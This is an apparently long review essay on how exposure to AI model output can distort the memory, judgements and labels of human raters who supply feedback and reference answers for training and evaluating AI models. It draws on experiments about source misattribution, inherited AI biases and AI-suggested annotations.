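Source memory differs somewhat between the two rows, but guessing differs far more. People who had forgotten whose idea it was guessed "AI" 11% of the time when they had written the sentence themselves and 63% of the time when the chatbot had written it. They seem to have assumed, perhaps without noticing, that an idea expressed in their own words was probably their own. The assumption of equal memory may be wrong, since people often remember things better when they produced them, so the values are best treated as approximate. But only a very large difference in memory could produce this gap without any change in guessing.

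Zindulka and colleagues ran into the same problem when they first tried to model the idea and the sentence together. Their model could not reproduce how strongly a person's two answers about one item were correlated, so they fitted two separate models. These matched the average answers well but still failed a check on how answers varied together. The researchers advise treating the estimates as averages over all the items. The 62% is therefore a better starting point than the 35% for text that a person has rewritten.

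### Readers may not register that the source is an AI

The participants in that experiment operated the chatbot themselves, so at the time they knew when they were using it. People who only read AI-generated text may never store its source in memory.

Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *Who—or What—Told You?*, asked 101 German speakers to imagine they were preparing for a pub quiz. The participants read descriptions of six websites. Three had AI-written content, like ChatGPT, and three had human-written content, like Wikipedia, but the researchers did not point out this division. The participants then read 84 trivia statements, each in a simplified screenshot of one of the sites. The researchers had chosen statements that most people would be unsure about, such as the claim that volleyball was invented in Massachusetts. After a short unrelated task, the participants took a surprise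 test with the 84 statements and 42 new ones. For each statement, they said either that it was new or which site it had come from.

Wrong answers can show whether people remember what kind of source a statement came from. Someone who has forgotten that a statement came from ChatGPT, but remembers that it came from an AI, will guess another AI site such as Gemini rather than Wikipedia. Wrong answers should therefore fall within the right group of sites more often than chance would predict if people remember the kind of source. Metzger and colleagues used a multinomial model with an extra step to measure this kind of memory.

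Participants remembered the statements well, with an estimated 0.79 probability of detecting whether a statement was old or new. But when they had forgotten which site a statement came from, the estimated probability that they still remembered it came from an AI was 0.00. The matching probability for statements from human-written sites was 0.12, small but reliably above zero. The estimate for AI sites has a standard error of 0.06, so the true value could be about as high as the one for human sites.

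Metzger and colleagues warn that this may have little to do with AI. Participants hardly ever remembered the individual site either, with probabilities of 0.01 for AI sites and 0.05 for human ones. Perhaps they had not paid attention to the sources, since someone studying for a pub quiz has no obvious reason to. The researchers planned a follow-up in the US that would make the sources more noticeable.

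Even with an explicit label, people may not remember the source. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, 58.5% of the participants who read texts labelled as AI-written later said that no source had been given. Of the 159 who recalled a source, 135 correctly named ChatGPT or an AI, which is only about a third of everyone given the label. Some of the others may never have read the label.

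These readers chose between outside sources, or between an outside source and none. Nobody asked them whether they already knew the information, so neither study shows people mistaking an AI's claims for their own knowledge. The studies do suggest that a reader can remember a claim but forget that an AI made it, which is a step towards that mistake.

### How much of this applies to raters

In the experiment by Zindulka and colleagues, people made the most errors after writing up the chatbot's idea, which is the condition closest to the Suez case. The participants also resemble raters more than most of the students in earlier experiments do. They were adults of many ages doing paid work on a screen, and about a week later they took a memory test they had not expected.

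But the participants who claimed 62% of the chatbot's ideas had written a whole new sentence around a few keywords, whereas the Suez rater made only light edits. None of the four conditions involved that kind of editing, because participants who used the chatbot for a sentence could delete words but not add any. The rate for lightly edited answers probably falls between that 62% and the 21% that people claimed when the chatbot had done everything, and it should get closer to 62% the more a rater rewrites.

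The 62% also doesn't measure how often something in Monday's text will turn up in next week's reference answer, because Zindulka and colleagues showed people the sentences and asked about them, whereas the rater has to think of the date herself. Perfect and Stark's participants had to recall the ideas unaided, and claimed as their own only 11% to 13% of those they had improved. If a rater remembered one in ten of the model's claims when writing a later answer, and took 62% of those for her own, about 6% of the model's claims would reach her answer and she would believe they were hers. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real one for raters.

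People can forget a lot about AI-assisted work within days. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), participants wrote with AI and answered a voluntary follow-up survey about three days later. Of those who had worked as usual, 45.6% could recall the topic of their first task, compared with 64.6% of those who had received prompts to reflect as they worked. Many people did not answer the survey, and the estimate of the prompts' effect is very imprecise. The study measured memory for the work, not for its source. But a rater who has forgotten a task has lost her best clue to the source of a date she saw in it, even though she may still remember the date.

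A rater who only reviews model output has an advantage over these participants because she can trace a claim to the model by remembering that she saw it at work. Participants in the experiment could not identify a source just by remembering that they saw the material in the tool, because half of that material was their own. A rater who both edits model answers and writes reference answers in the same tool does not have this advantage.

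A wrong answer about the source does not prove that the chatbot changed anyone's mind, either. The problems were familiar, and many participants had probably heard of banning plastic bags or planting trees long before the experiment. One said the ocean plastic questions were easy because she or he knew the topic well. Someone who would have suggested the same idea without the chatbot can be wrong about where it came from that day and still hold an independent view. In feedback data, this would be source misattribution without contamination. It should happen less often with specific facts, since a rater is unlikely to come up with the same wrong date on her own unless it is an easy mistake to make, like 1859.

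It's also unclear whether AI makes the problem worse than a human collaborator would. Zindulka and colleagues compared working with a chatbot to working alone, with no group that got ideas from another person. They also tested everyone only once. *Bayreuth Study Reveals Memory Gaps Regarding AI-Generated Content* (2026), a University of Bayreuth press release, reports that the chance of correctly naming the AI "falls" to 37.7% after seven days, but without a test on the first day, the size of any drop is unknown. People might have made many of the same errors an hour after finishing, particularly if they disagreed about what counted as the idea. In either case, the lead researcher's advice in the release to document the origin of content from the outset makes sense.

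Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of either experiment in 2026, so the 37.7% comes from one sample, one small chatbot and one way of asking the question. The participants were also writing, not grading, so these results, like the older ones, are relevant to preference labels only where a rater's label depends on what she thinks she knows about the subject.

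## Does a model's influence last after its output is gone?

A rater can keep repeating a model's errors without being wrong about where anything came from. Suppose a company shows her a model's suggested grade beside every answer she marks, and the model always grades short answers too low. After a month the company removes the suggestions, but she still marks short answers down out of habit. She may not be recalling any particular answer or grade, in which case she has no memory to assign to the wrong source. She might even remember that the model graded short answers harshly.

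Her grades are still contaminated, because she would have graded differently if she had never seen the model's grades. Experiments on this kind of influence also fill a gap in the memory research, because their participants mostly give verdicts, as raters do when they produce preference labels, rather than producing ideas as people did in the cryptomnesia experiments.

### Repeating a biased AI's errors without it

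Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked people to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture was a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells, and a patient had the disease if more than half of the cells were dark (or light, for half of the participants). Some participants also saw a label above each picture, "positive" or "negative", which they believed came from an AI but which the researchers had scripted. In the first two experiments, the labels were right for 50 of the 60 pictures and wrong for all ten pictures with 40% dark cells. Those ten pictures showed tissue from healthy patients but were labelled "positive".

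In the first experiment, 169 psychology students did the task with or without the labels. Those with the labels got an average of 2.2 of the ten critical pictures wrong, compared with 0.7 for those without. The second and third experiments, with about 200 people each, added a phase in which the people who had used the AI worked without it.

| Experiment | Group | Critical pictures wrong in phase 1 | Critical pictures wrong in phase 2 |
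|---|---|---|---|
| Second | AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Second | Alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Third | AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Third | Alone, then AI | 7% | 37% |

Both groups got nearly all the other pictures right, so people who had used the AI were making its particular error, not just being careless. In the second experiment, their error rate halved when the AI was removed but was still more than three times that of people who had never used it. In the third, it barely fell. The standard deviation in that unaided phase was 38 percentage points around an average of 33%, so some people probably made the AI's error on most of the critical pictures while many others rarely did.

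Working alone first did not protect people from the AI's errors, although Vicente and Matute had expected it to. In the third experiment, the people who began alone showed that they could do the task, but they still got 37% of the critical pictures wrong once the AI's labels appeared.

The unaided phases also included five new pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no right answer. In the third experiment, people who had already used the AI classified 3.7 of the five in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.7 for those who had not used it yet. In the second experiment, the figures were 2.9 and 2.2. The AI had never labelled such a picture, so people can't have been recalling its labels.

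Participants who used the AI may instead have learned a new threshold. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about a later version of the task, which Vicente, Matute and colleagues gave to 86 medical students. Someone who comes to treat 40% dark cells as enough for a diagnosis will get the critical pictures wrong, call the evenly split ones positive, and get everything else right. The medical students' results fit this. Working alone, students who had used the AI got 26% of the critical pictures wrong, compared with 1% for students who hadn't. They classified 76% of the evenly split pictures in the AI's direction, compared with 39%, and did very slightly better on the remaining pictures.

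Another possibility is that people had stopped looking closely at the pictures and needed time to start again. Vicente and Matute doubt that this is the whole explanation, because it doesn't account for the evenly split pictures and because the errors should then have faded during the unaided phase. It could still explain part of the drop in the second experiment.

The influence lasted after the labels were removed, but all of these unaided phases came straight after the AI phase, so we can't tell whether it would last overnight.

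Telling people that the AI makes mistakes may reduce the effect. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, told some of 175 students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told others that 80% were correct, and told the rest nothing about its accuracy. The three groups got 13%, 20% and 29% of the critical pictures wrong with the AI, and 7%, 13% and 19% wrong once it was off. This is the order one would expect if warnings help, but the differences after the AI was off could be due to chance. In a further experiment with a more general warning, people who had used the AI still made more errors than people who had worked alone throughout.

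### First judgements that drift

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested what happens when people make hundreds of judgments, each before seeing a model's opinion. This order seems to protect each judgment from the opinion that follows it.

Fifty participants saw twelve faces for half a second and said whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. They then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. The AI was a small image-recognition network that the researchers had trained on earlier participants' answers. Those participants had answered "more sad" 53% of the time, when the right figure was 50%, and the network did so 65% of the time.

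Participants changed their answer 33% of the time when the AI disagreed with them, and almost never when it agreed. Their first answers, which they gave before seeing the AI's answer for the same faces, also shifted. Working alone beforehand, they had answered "more sad" for 49.9% of the sets of faces. Over 300 trials with the AI, an average of 56.3% of their first answers were "more sad", rising from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last, close to the AI's own rate of 65%. Judging first, a common safeguard, therefore did not prevent the AI's earlier answers from influencing participants.

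Glickman and Sharot also ran the experiment with answers from other people in place of the AI's, and with false labels on both.

| Whose answers participants saw | Whose answers they thought they saw | Changed their answer after a disagreement | First answers of "more sad", first block to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 50.7% to 61.4% |
| AI | Another person | 17% | 50.5% to 55.3% |
| Other people | AI | 32% | 49.0% to 54.6% |
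| Other people | Another person | 11% | No reliable change |

Whether people changed an answer depended mostly on whether they thought the disagreement came from an AI. The drift in their first answers depended on both how the source was labelled and what it answered. The AI's answers leaned further in one direction than people's did, and Glickman and Sharot suggest that AI judgements are also less noisy, which makes a bias easier to pick up. A rater who works with one model family for weeks gets a similarly steady signal if the model's errors are consistent.

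The AI's output was never gone for long in this experiment, since participants saw another answer every few seconds, and Glickman and Sharot say that nobody yet knows how long the drift lasts. They did remove the output in a separate experiment, in which a hundred people chose which of six faces most likely belonged to a financial manager. Half of them then looked at pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men, while the other half looked at abstract patterns. When everyone repeated the task, the share of choices that went to white men rose from 32% to 38% in the Stable Diffusion group and stayed about the same in the other. So looking at a model's output, even with no advice to follow or reject, can shift later judgements a little, at least for a few minutes.

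### Do people get better or worse at the task itself?

In the experiments with tissue and faces, researchers planted an error and then checked whether it persisted. Other researchers have studied more generally how people perform alone after working with an AI. This matters for raters because a company may rely on a rater to check its models for months, and her skill could change in that time.

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026), 67 people judged whether pairs of headlines and images were real or fake, in three sessions over four weeks. In each session they judged four items alone, discussed those items with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, judged the items again, and then judged new ones alone. The chatbot raised their accuracy by about 21 percentage points while they used it. But their accuracy on the new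 items was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first.

The experiment had no group that did the same task without a chatbot, so this result may not reflect a loss of skill. People may have become bored, or the later items may have been harder. Accuracy at the start of each session, before that day's conversations, is a better measure of lasting skill. It fell by 6.8 points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence or tiredness within a session explains part of the steeper fall.

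The drop in accuracy on the new items came almost entirely from the fake ones. Accuracy on the real items hardly changed, though it should have risen if people had just become more willing to call items real.

Even a large experiment with a comparison group can leave the question open. Bastani and colleagues (2025) had high-school students practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot designed as a tutor, or neither, and then gave them an exam without AI a few minutes later. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by about 14 points out of 100, but students who had used it scored 5 points lower on the exam than the group without AI. The tutor raised practice scores by 36 points and left exam scores about the same. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reproduced the 5-point drop from the original data but found it much less certain than it looked, because the experiment assigned whole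 classrooms to each condition and included only 44 of them. With methods suited to so few classrooms, the plausible range runs from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 1.5, so the result is weaker evidence that chatbots harm learning than many people have taken it to be.

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, found that some of the benefit of using an AI assistant lasted after people stopped using it. They asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to answer an email from an imaginary boss by diagnosing a business problem, with or without an assistant running GPT-4.1. Immediately afterwards, everyone answered questions about the problem without AI. People who had used the assistant did no worse on these questions than people who had not, and those with less education did 0.17 standard deviations better. Follow-up answers were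 much better only among people who had used the assistant heavily and put in effort themselves. However, people chose how hard to work, so effort may not be the cause.

This is encouraging for an employer who wants workers to learn from AI, but less so for a company that wants a second opinion. The follow-up questions were about the same business problem, so someone who identified its root cause may have been repeating what the assistant had told her. If she were a rater, her answer would be contaminated even though it was correct, like a Suez reference answer that gives the right year because the model supplied it.

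Percentages of right answers can also hide a threshold shift like the one in the tissue experiments. Cabitza and Vicente (2026) gave medical students AI advice on simulated diagnoses and told some of them whether they and the AI had been right. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues calculate that students who had received this feedback later got 56% of a difficult set of cases right on their own, compared with 48% for those who had received only advice. But the right answer to every case in that set was "positive", and the students with feedback did slightly worse on the easier cases. They may therefore have become more willing to say "positive" without becoming better at diagnosis.

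### When the influence is on opinions

Raters judge many things that have no answer as definite as a cell count, such as whether a response is fair or an argument is convincing. The closest evidence on these judgements comes from experiments on opinions.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them used a writing assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant affected what people wrote, and in a survey afterwards their own opinions had also shifted towards its side. A rater who edits a model's text and then judges the matter herself is in a similar position. But people may also have wanted their survey answers to agree with the posts they had just written, and the survey can't show whether they would have given the same answers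 a month later.

The effects of open persuasion can last for months. Corbett and Tangen (2026) recruited 375 people who strongly believed a misconception about psychology. Some discussed it with an AI that argued against it, some read an accurate textbook passage, and some talked to an AI about something neutral. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the results, which measure belief on a scale from 0 to 100. Right after the conversation, belief in the misconception was 37 points lower among people who had discussed it with the AI than in the neutral group. Two months later, the gap was 21 points.

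Most of that narrowing seems to have come from the neutral group, whose belief fell by about 10 points although nobody had corrected them. The researchers had picked each person's strongest misconception, and extreme ratings tend to be less extreme when measured again. Belief among those who had argued with the AI rose by only about 6 points. The AI's smaller advantage over the textbook passage also mostly lasted, going from 10 points at first to 8 after two months.

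These people changed their minds for reasons that the AI gave them openly, and their new belief was more accurate. Even so, two months later a company could not treat their answers on that topic as independent of the AI. By then some might have forgotten the conversation but kept its conclusion, though the belief ratings can't show how many.

### Did people notice?

Glickman and Sharot compared how much people felt an AI had influenced them with how much it actually had, in a different task from the one with faces. 120 people watched a cloud of moving dots and estimated what percentage were moving to the right. Then, before seeing an algorithm's estimate, they decided how much weight to give it. Each person worked with three algorithms: an accurate one, one that overestimated by about 25 points, and one that was wrong by a similar amount in random directions.

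With the biased algorithm, people's own first estimates rose by about 2 points on average, and by about 5 in a follow-up where people worked only with that algorithm. With the accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. At the end, people said the accurate algorithm had influenced their responses more than the biased one, but by Glickman and Sharot's calculations, the two had influenced them equally.

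People underestimated the biased algorithm's influence relative to the accurate one's, which is a weaker finding than total unawareness. The finding also depends on putting gains in accuracy and in bias on a common scale, and there is no obviously right way to do that. Some people may also have been thinking of the weight they knowingly gave each algorithm, not of any drift in their own estimates.

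Vicente and Matute asked whether people had noticed the AI's errors. In their 2023 experiments, 58% of those who had used the AI in the second experiment said they had, as did 81% of all participants in the third, where a quarter of the AI's labels were wrong. In their 2026 experiment, students who were told nothing about the AI's accuracy guessed on average that it was wrong 22% of the time. The true figure was 17%, and their guess was closer than that of either group that had been given a figure, yet they copied the AI's errors the most. Noticing that a model makes mistakes is evidently not enough to avoid repeating them. Participants who made more of the AI's errors while using it tended to say that they had followed its advice more. This suggests that people have some idea of how much they rely on an AI while they are using it, but not that they know their later, unaided judgements are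 still influenced by it.

Rani and colleagues asked participants whether the chatbot had taught them to tell real from fake. Eighteen of the 67 doubted this in the first session but believed it by the last, while the whole group's accuracy on new items fell. The categories behind that count are loose, since quotations from one participant illustrate two of them, and the chatbot may not have caused the drop in accuracy. Still, a rater's belief that a model has improved their judgement is poor evidence that it has.

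The other results show only changes in people's responses: the drift in judging faces, the choice of financial managers, the exam scores, the answers about the business problem, and the ratings of misconceptions. Neither these measures nor the questions about influence and errors record where people thought their answers came from, so they can't show source misattribution. They do show contamination where the AI changed people's later answers.

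## Which human feedback is exposed to this error?

Companies ask raters for several kinds of judgement, and exposure to a model matters more for some than for others. The table lists seven common tasks. The last column gives possible routes suggested by the experiments, but nobody seems to have measured how often most of them occur.

| Task | What the company usually assumes | How exposure could enter |
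|---|---|---|
| Comparing two responses | Each rater reaches her own verdict, apart from other raters and from any AI | She checks the responses against "facts" from earlier outputs, or asks a chatbot which is right |
| Writing a demonstration, an example answer for the model to imitate | The answer comes from a person | She remembers an earlier output or pastes in a chatbot's answer |
| Editing a model's answer | The edit shows what the rater would change | The model's text is in front of her, and she may later take its content for her own |
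| Writing reasons or a rubric, a list of scoring criteria | The reasons or criteria reflect her own standards | She takes them from the answers she has just read |
| Reviewing labels that an AI suggests | She would have corrected any wrong label | She accepts a plausible suggestion that she would not have thought of |
| Rating the same item again | The second rating doesn't depend on the first | She remembers her first rating, or sees the same AI suggestion both times |
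| Writing a reference answer for evaluation | The answer owes nothing to the model it will grade | She remembers the model's claim and believes she already knew it, as in the Suez case |

### Comparing and editing responses

Companies ask several people to compare the same two responses to get separate opinions, but raters who never see each other's answers can still share an error if they have all read it in earlier outputs. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset from NVIDIA, three to five "independent annotators" judged each pair, and researchers kept the three annotations that agreed most. If most of the annotators shared an error, this filter could drop the annotation from the one who recognized it.

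Projects have different rules about whether raters may consult a model. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a related NVIDIA dataset whose raters could check facts on the internet but could not use language models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes raters who could consult a search engine or leading models from several companies. The process included a ready-made query to the model about whether a response was correct. The raters still read the responses, but they saved a lot of time because they no longer had to question the model themselves. Labels from this process may be accurate and may train a good reward model, but they can't serve as an independent check on the models that the raters consulted.

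Some raters may also encounter the same model's errors repeatedly. A reward model can quickly become less accurate when the main model's output changes, so Meta gathered new comparisons of the latest version of *Llama 2* (2023) before each round of tuning. Lambert counts 14 stages of this data collection. It is hard to find out how many raters take part in several stages because, as of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all their human preference data along with the methods used to collect it.

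For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta also asked raters to improve the response they preferred, by editing it or telling the model how to revise it. Some of the data therefore ranks the edited response first, the chosen one second and the rejected one third. Suppose the chosen response wrongly dates the canal's opening to 1859 and the rater doesn't notice. The edited version has the same date, so ranking it above the chosen one gives a reward model no information about the date. But if the rejected response had the right year, two responses with the wrong year now rank above it.

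That mistake is an oversight, not a false memory. The risk of false memory comes later, because this task routinely involves improving other people's ideas, which increased false claims of ownership the most in the Plymouth experiments.

A company also doesn't always want an editor's own opinion. Wang and colleagues had one group of people write feedback on responses and another group edit the responses to follow that feedback. Early on, editors often changed what they thought needed changing instead, and the researchers used those edits as examples of bad edits. Except in coding tasks, the edited answers were on average within 100 characters of the length of the originals, and the researchers note that the edits kept most of the original text. A company that later used such answers as human-written references would be comparing the model largely with its own words or those of a similar model.

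### Reviewing a model's suggestions

Companies and researchers also save work by having a model label the data and asking people to correct it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) describes an experiment that tested how much this changes the labels, with 410 annotators and over 7,000 annotations. The main dataset had 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about vaccine decisions and community support during the pandemic. Annotators chose from 20 labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism", and could apply several to one excerpt. Five people labelled each excerpt in each condition, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

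Some annotators worked without help. Others saw GPT-4's suggested labels as plain text, as text that named an AI as the source, or as highlighted options in the form. The share of GPT-4's labels that matched the majority's rose from 40% without suggestions to between 81% and 87% with them, depending on the format. The share that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to between 28% and 38%. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from an AI evidently did little to stop them from accepting the labels.

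Schroeder and colleagues then used the human labels as an answer key to grade GPT-4. They measured its performance with the F1 score, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the model's uses of a label that match the key, and recall is the share of the key's uses of that label that the model finds. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose the key has a label on 20 excerpts, and the model applies that label to 40, including 16 of those 20. Precision is 16/40 = 0.40, recall is 16/20 = 0.80, and F1 is about 0.53. A perfect F1 is 1, and F1 is low if either precision or recall is low.

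GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 when researchers graded it against labels from people who had worked alone, and 0.79 when they used labels from people who had seen its suggestions as text. GPT-4's own labels were the same both times, so the whole gain came from the change in the human labels. The score of Meta's Llama rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the researchers graded it against labels from people who had seen its suggestions.

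GPT-4's suggestions also changed what a reader would conclude about the conversations. Working alone, annotators found four excerpts in which people had based their vaccine decisions on data, but with the suggestions they found 19.

Some of the change may have been an improvement, since a busy annotator can miss a theme that a suggestion includes. The labels were matters of interpretation, so there was no independent answer to check them against. But even if the assisted labels were better, the 0.79 doesn't measure how well GPT-4 agrees with people who work without it.

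This was not a memory error, because the suggestions were on the screen while people chose their labels. The researchers didn't test whether anyone later forgot where a label had come from. They also didn't remove the suggestions to see whether people kept following them, as Vicente and Matute did with pictures of tissue. The annotators may have found the suggestions convincing, anchored on them, or wanted to save effort. But they spent longer on each excerpt with GPT-4's suggestions, an average of 66 to 79 seconds compared with 54 without, partly because they had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. They also felt more confident in their answers. These were crowd workers doing an unfamiliar task, and Schroeder and colleagues note that specialists might reject more suggestions.

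### What a written reason can show

Researchers can look for a model's influence by asking raters to explain their judgements. Some projects already collect such explanations. Wang and colleagues, for example, asked for two to ten sentences on how helpful each response was. If a rater's reasons are her own, they might reveal whether she reached her verdict independently.

Wu tested how well people's reasons match their choices. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from a public Anthropic dataset. For ten of the pairs, a new page then asked them to explain their choice. Six of these pages showed the response they had chosen, and four showed the one they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it. Participants raised no objection to 182 of the 200 swaps (91%). Wu then sorted the written reasons by which response they referred to.

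| What the participant wrote | Number of swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the chosen response | 18 | 9% |
| Reasons that fit the response the participant had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fit the response Wu had swapped in | 42 | 21% |
| Praise too vague to fit either response in particular | 71 | 35.5% |

One participant chose an answer that used the planet Venus to explain the name "morning star". The swapped answer said that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised the swapped answer as "specific and accurate".

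The 91% doesn't measure how many preference labels are wrong. Real platforms don't swap people's choices, and they often keep both responses on the screen, which would make a swap easier to notice. The participants' original choices might all have been sound. Some participants also noticed more than they said at the time, since nine who hadn't objected to any of their swaps described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards.

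The experiment shows that a written reason is weak evidence of where a judgement came from. Of the 111 reasons that fitted one response in particular, 42 (38%) fitted the one the participant had rejected. The exact share is uncertain because AI models did the first sorting and some reasons may have been hard to classify. But people can evidently explain a judgement using whatever is in front of them when they write. A rater who marks down an answer because of something she read in another model's output could give a sensible reason that doesn't mention that output.

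Rubrics carry a similar risk. In HealthBench, an OpenAI test of medical answers, GPT-4.1 scores responses on 48,000 evaluation points, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Someone who reads several models' answers to a question before writing the criteria may include what the answers mention and overlook what they all leave out. The models would then score well on criteria drawn partly from their own answers.

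### Repeat ratings and reference answers

Researchers sometimes ask a person to rate the same item twice to see whether her ratings are stable. This works only if the second rating doesn't depend on the first. If she remembers rating an answer 80 out of 100, she may repeat the 80 to be consistent. If an AI suggests 80 both times, the two ratings may agree because of the suggestion. So close agreement is weaker evidence of a stable opinion than it appears.

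Disagreement between repeat ratings is more informative. In a public dataset called PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found that one person had rated the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They examined 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and judged that in 25 of them the content gave the person no basis for a stable preference. Because they chose these cases for their differing scores, the results can't be used to estimate how often repeat ratings disagree. But the cases do show that a changed rating needn't mean that a model influenced the rater in the meantime.

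Demonstrations and reference answers leave the most room for source misattribution because raters write them from what they know. If a demonstration teaches a model to write a polite email, it hardly matters whether the rater remembered a phrase from another model, but misattribution matters much more when a company is paying an expert to supply knowledge its model lacks. Lambert reports that carefully written human answers were central to early post-training, and that companies now mostly buy prompts and tasks at the limit of what models can do. An expert who repeats the model's own mistakes on those tasks would not be supplying the missing knowledge.

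A company that wants the best reference answers has good reason to let its experts start from a model's draft, even though the result is no longer an independent check. The Decoder reports that OpenAI compared answers doctors wrote unaided with answers they produced by editing a model's output. With models from September 2024, the doctors' edits improved the answers, while the answers they wrote unaided scored lowest. By April 2025, newer models were outscoring the doctors. OpenAI kept the two kinds of answer separate, but a doctor who writes an answer "unaided" may have already read a chatbot's answer to the same question.

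### Raters who use chatbots on purpose

Some raters ask a chatbot and submit its answer. They know where the answer came from when they submit it, so this isn't a memory error. A company can forbid this, block pasting or look for signs of chatbot use, but these measures wouldn't catch a rater who sincerely believes that a claim she remembers from a chatbot is her own.

Recent estimates suggest that deliberate use of language models is common among crowd workers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed workers using language models. This doesn't show what share of workers use them, but the paper also cites a 2025 study in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used language models for open-ended questions,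 and a 2023 estimate of 30% to 40% for writing tasks. Few of these workers were doing the long-term rating work that AI companies pay for, and their habits may not carry over to it.

All of these figures could be too low, because workers may not admit to using a chatbot and researchers can miss it. In the survey, 60% of researchers with more than five years' experience had noticed it, a higher rate than among those with one or two years. The signs they mentioned most were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast answers, which workers can easily avoid. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

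Nearly all of the 44 had expected the problem, and about three quarters of those who had took precautions, most often by warning workers not to use AI. After finding suspect answers, 57% of the 44 excluded at least some, and 14% kept some without special treatment.

Deliberate chatbot use could also lead to source misattribution later. A worker who asks a chatbot about the canal on Monday and rewrites its answer in her own words is in much the same position as the people Zindulka and colleagues studied, who often claimed such ideas as their own a week later. If she follows the rules the next week and writes from memory, she may still repeat the chatbot's claim. Software that looks for AI-generated text would probably find nothing, because she wrote the text herself.

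### Is there a settled preference to contaminate?

If raters often have no settled view, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue, it isn't obvious what exposure could contaminate. They distinguish genuine preferences from preferences constructed on the spot, answers from people with no opinion, and answers that result from careless reading or confusing instructions. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) similarly treats raters' judgements as survey measurements that partly reflect how the question is put. If so, a model's earlier output is one of many cues that affect a rating, and there may be no judgement independent of such cues.

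If a rater has no opinion on which of two greetings is better, protecting her from exposure won't give her an opinion, so the company would do better to drop the question.

But exposure can still harm the data as a whole. Suppose 1,000 raters have no preference between two responses and choose at random. About half will choose each, and the company can see that there is no preference to learn. Now suppose they have all spent weeks reading output from a model that tends to write in the style of the first response, and 60% of them choose that response. The company sees a clear majority, and collecting more labels from the same raters would only make it more confident, because a shared influence doesn't cancel out as random answers tend to.

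Constructed preferences may be especially easy to influence. One person in PRISM twice rated a chatbot's neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, giving it 87 one time and 54 the other. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the reply could seem either balanced or evasive, depending on what she had in mind. If she had just read several model answers that praised balance, she might have given it the higher rating both times.

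They also accept that someone who prefers A to B in 75% of contexts has a weak but usable preference. Exposure that raised the figure to 90% would contaminate the data, even though she never had a fixed answer. But their own results show that ratings can vary widely without any such influence. One person gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. With that much variation, it would take many ratings to detect a modest effect of exposure.

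### When does independence matter?

Whether a company should worry about exposure also depends on why it asks people for feedback. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles that raters can play: extension, evidence and authority.

With extension, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. Its designers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Because the designers did not want independent opinions, exposure to a model is harmful here only if it moves raters away from what the designers would have said. The designers can check for this by labelling some items themselves, and can overrule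 the raters, although they have probably read a lot of the model's output too.

When feedback serves as evidence, raters tell the designers something they don't already know. Coyne places Anthropic's 2022 work on helpful and harmless assistants mainly in this category, because Anthropic let its raters interpret those words for themselves and hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd". Coyne adds that the company discussed hard cases with raters on Slack, which mixed its views into theirs.

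Independence between raters matters most when the question is factual. If five raters are each right 70% of the time and err independently, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. If all five take their answer from the same model output, the majority is right only when that output is right, so five raters are no more accurate than one of them alone.

Raters can also provide evidence about what the public thinks, such as whether a joke is offensive. For this they need to resemble the public, but they don't need to be experts. A group that was representative when hired may become less so after months of reading one model's answers.

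When raters act as an authority, they decide how a system should behave because they represent the people it affects. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature" and recommends this role for politically controversial questions. Legislators are supposed to listen to arguments, so influence alone is not a problem. It would be more troubling if the raters had unknowingly taken their views from the system whose behaviour they were deciding.

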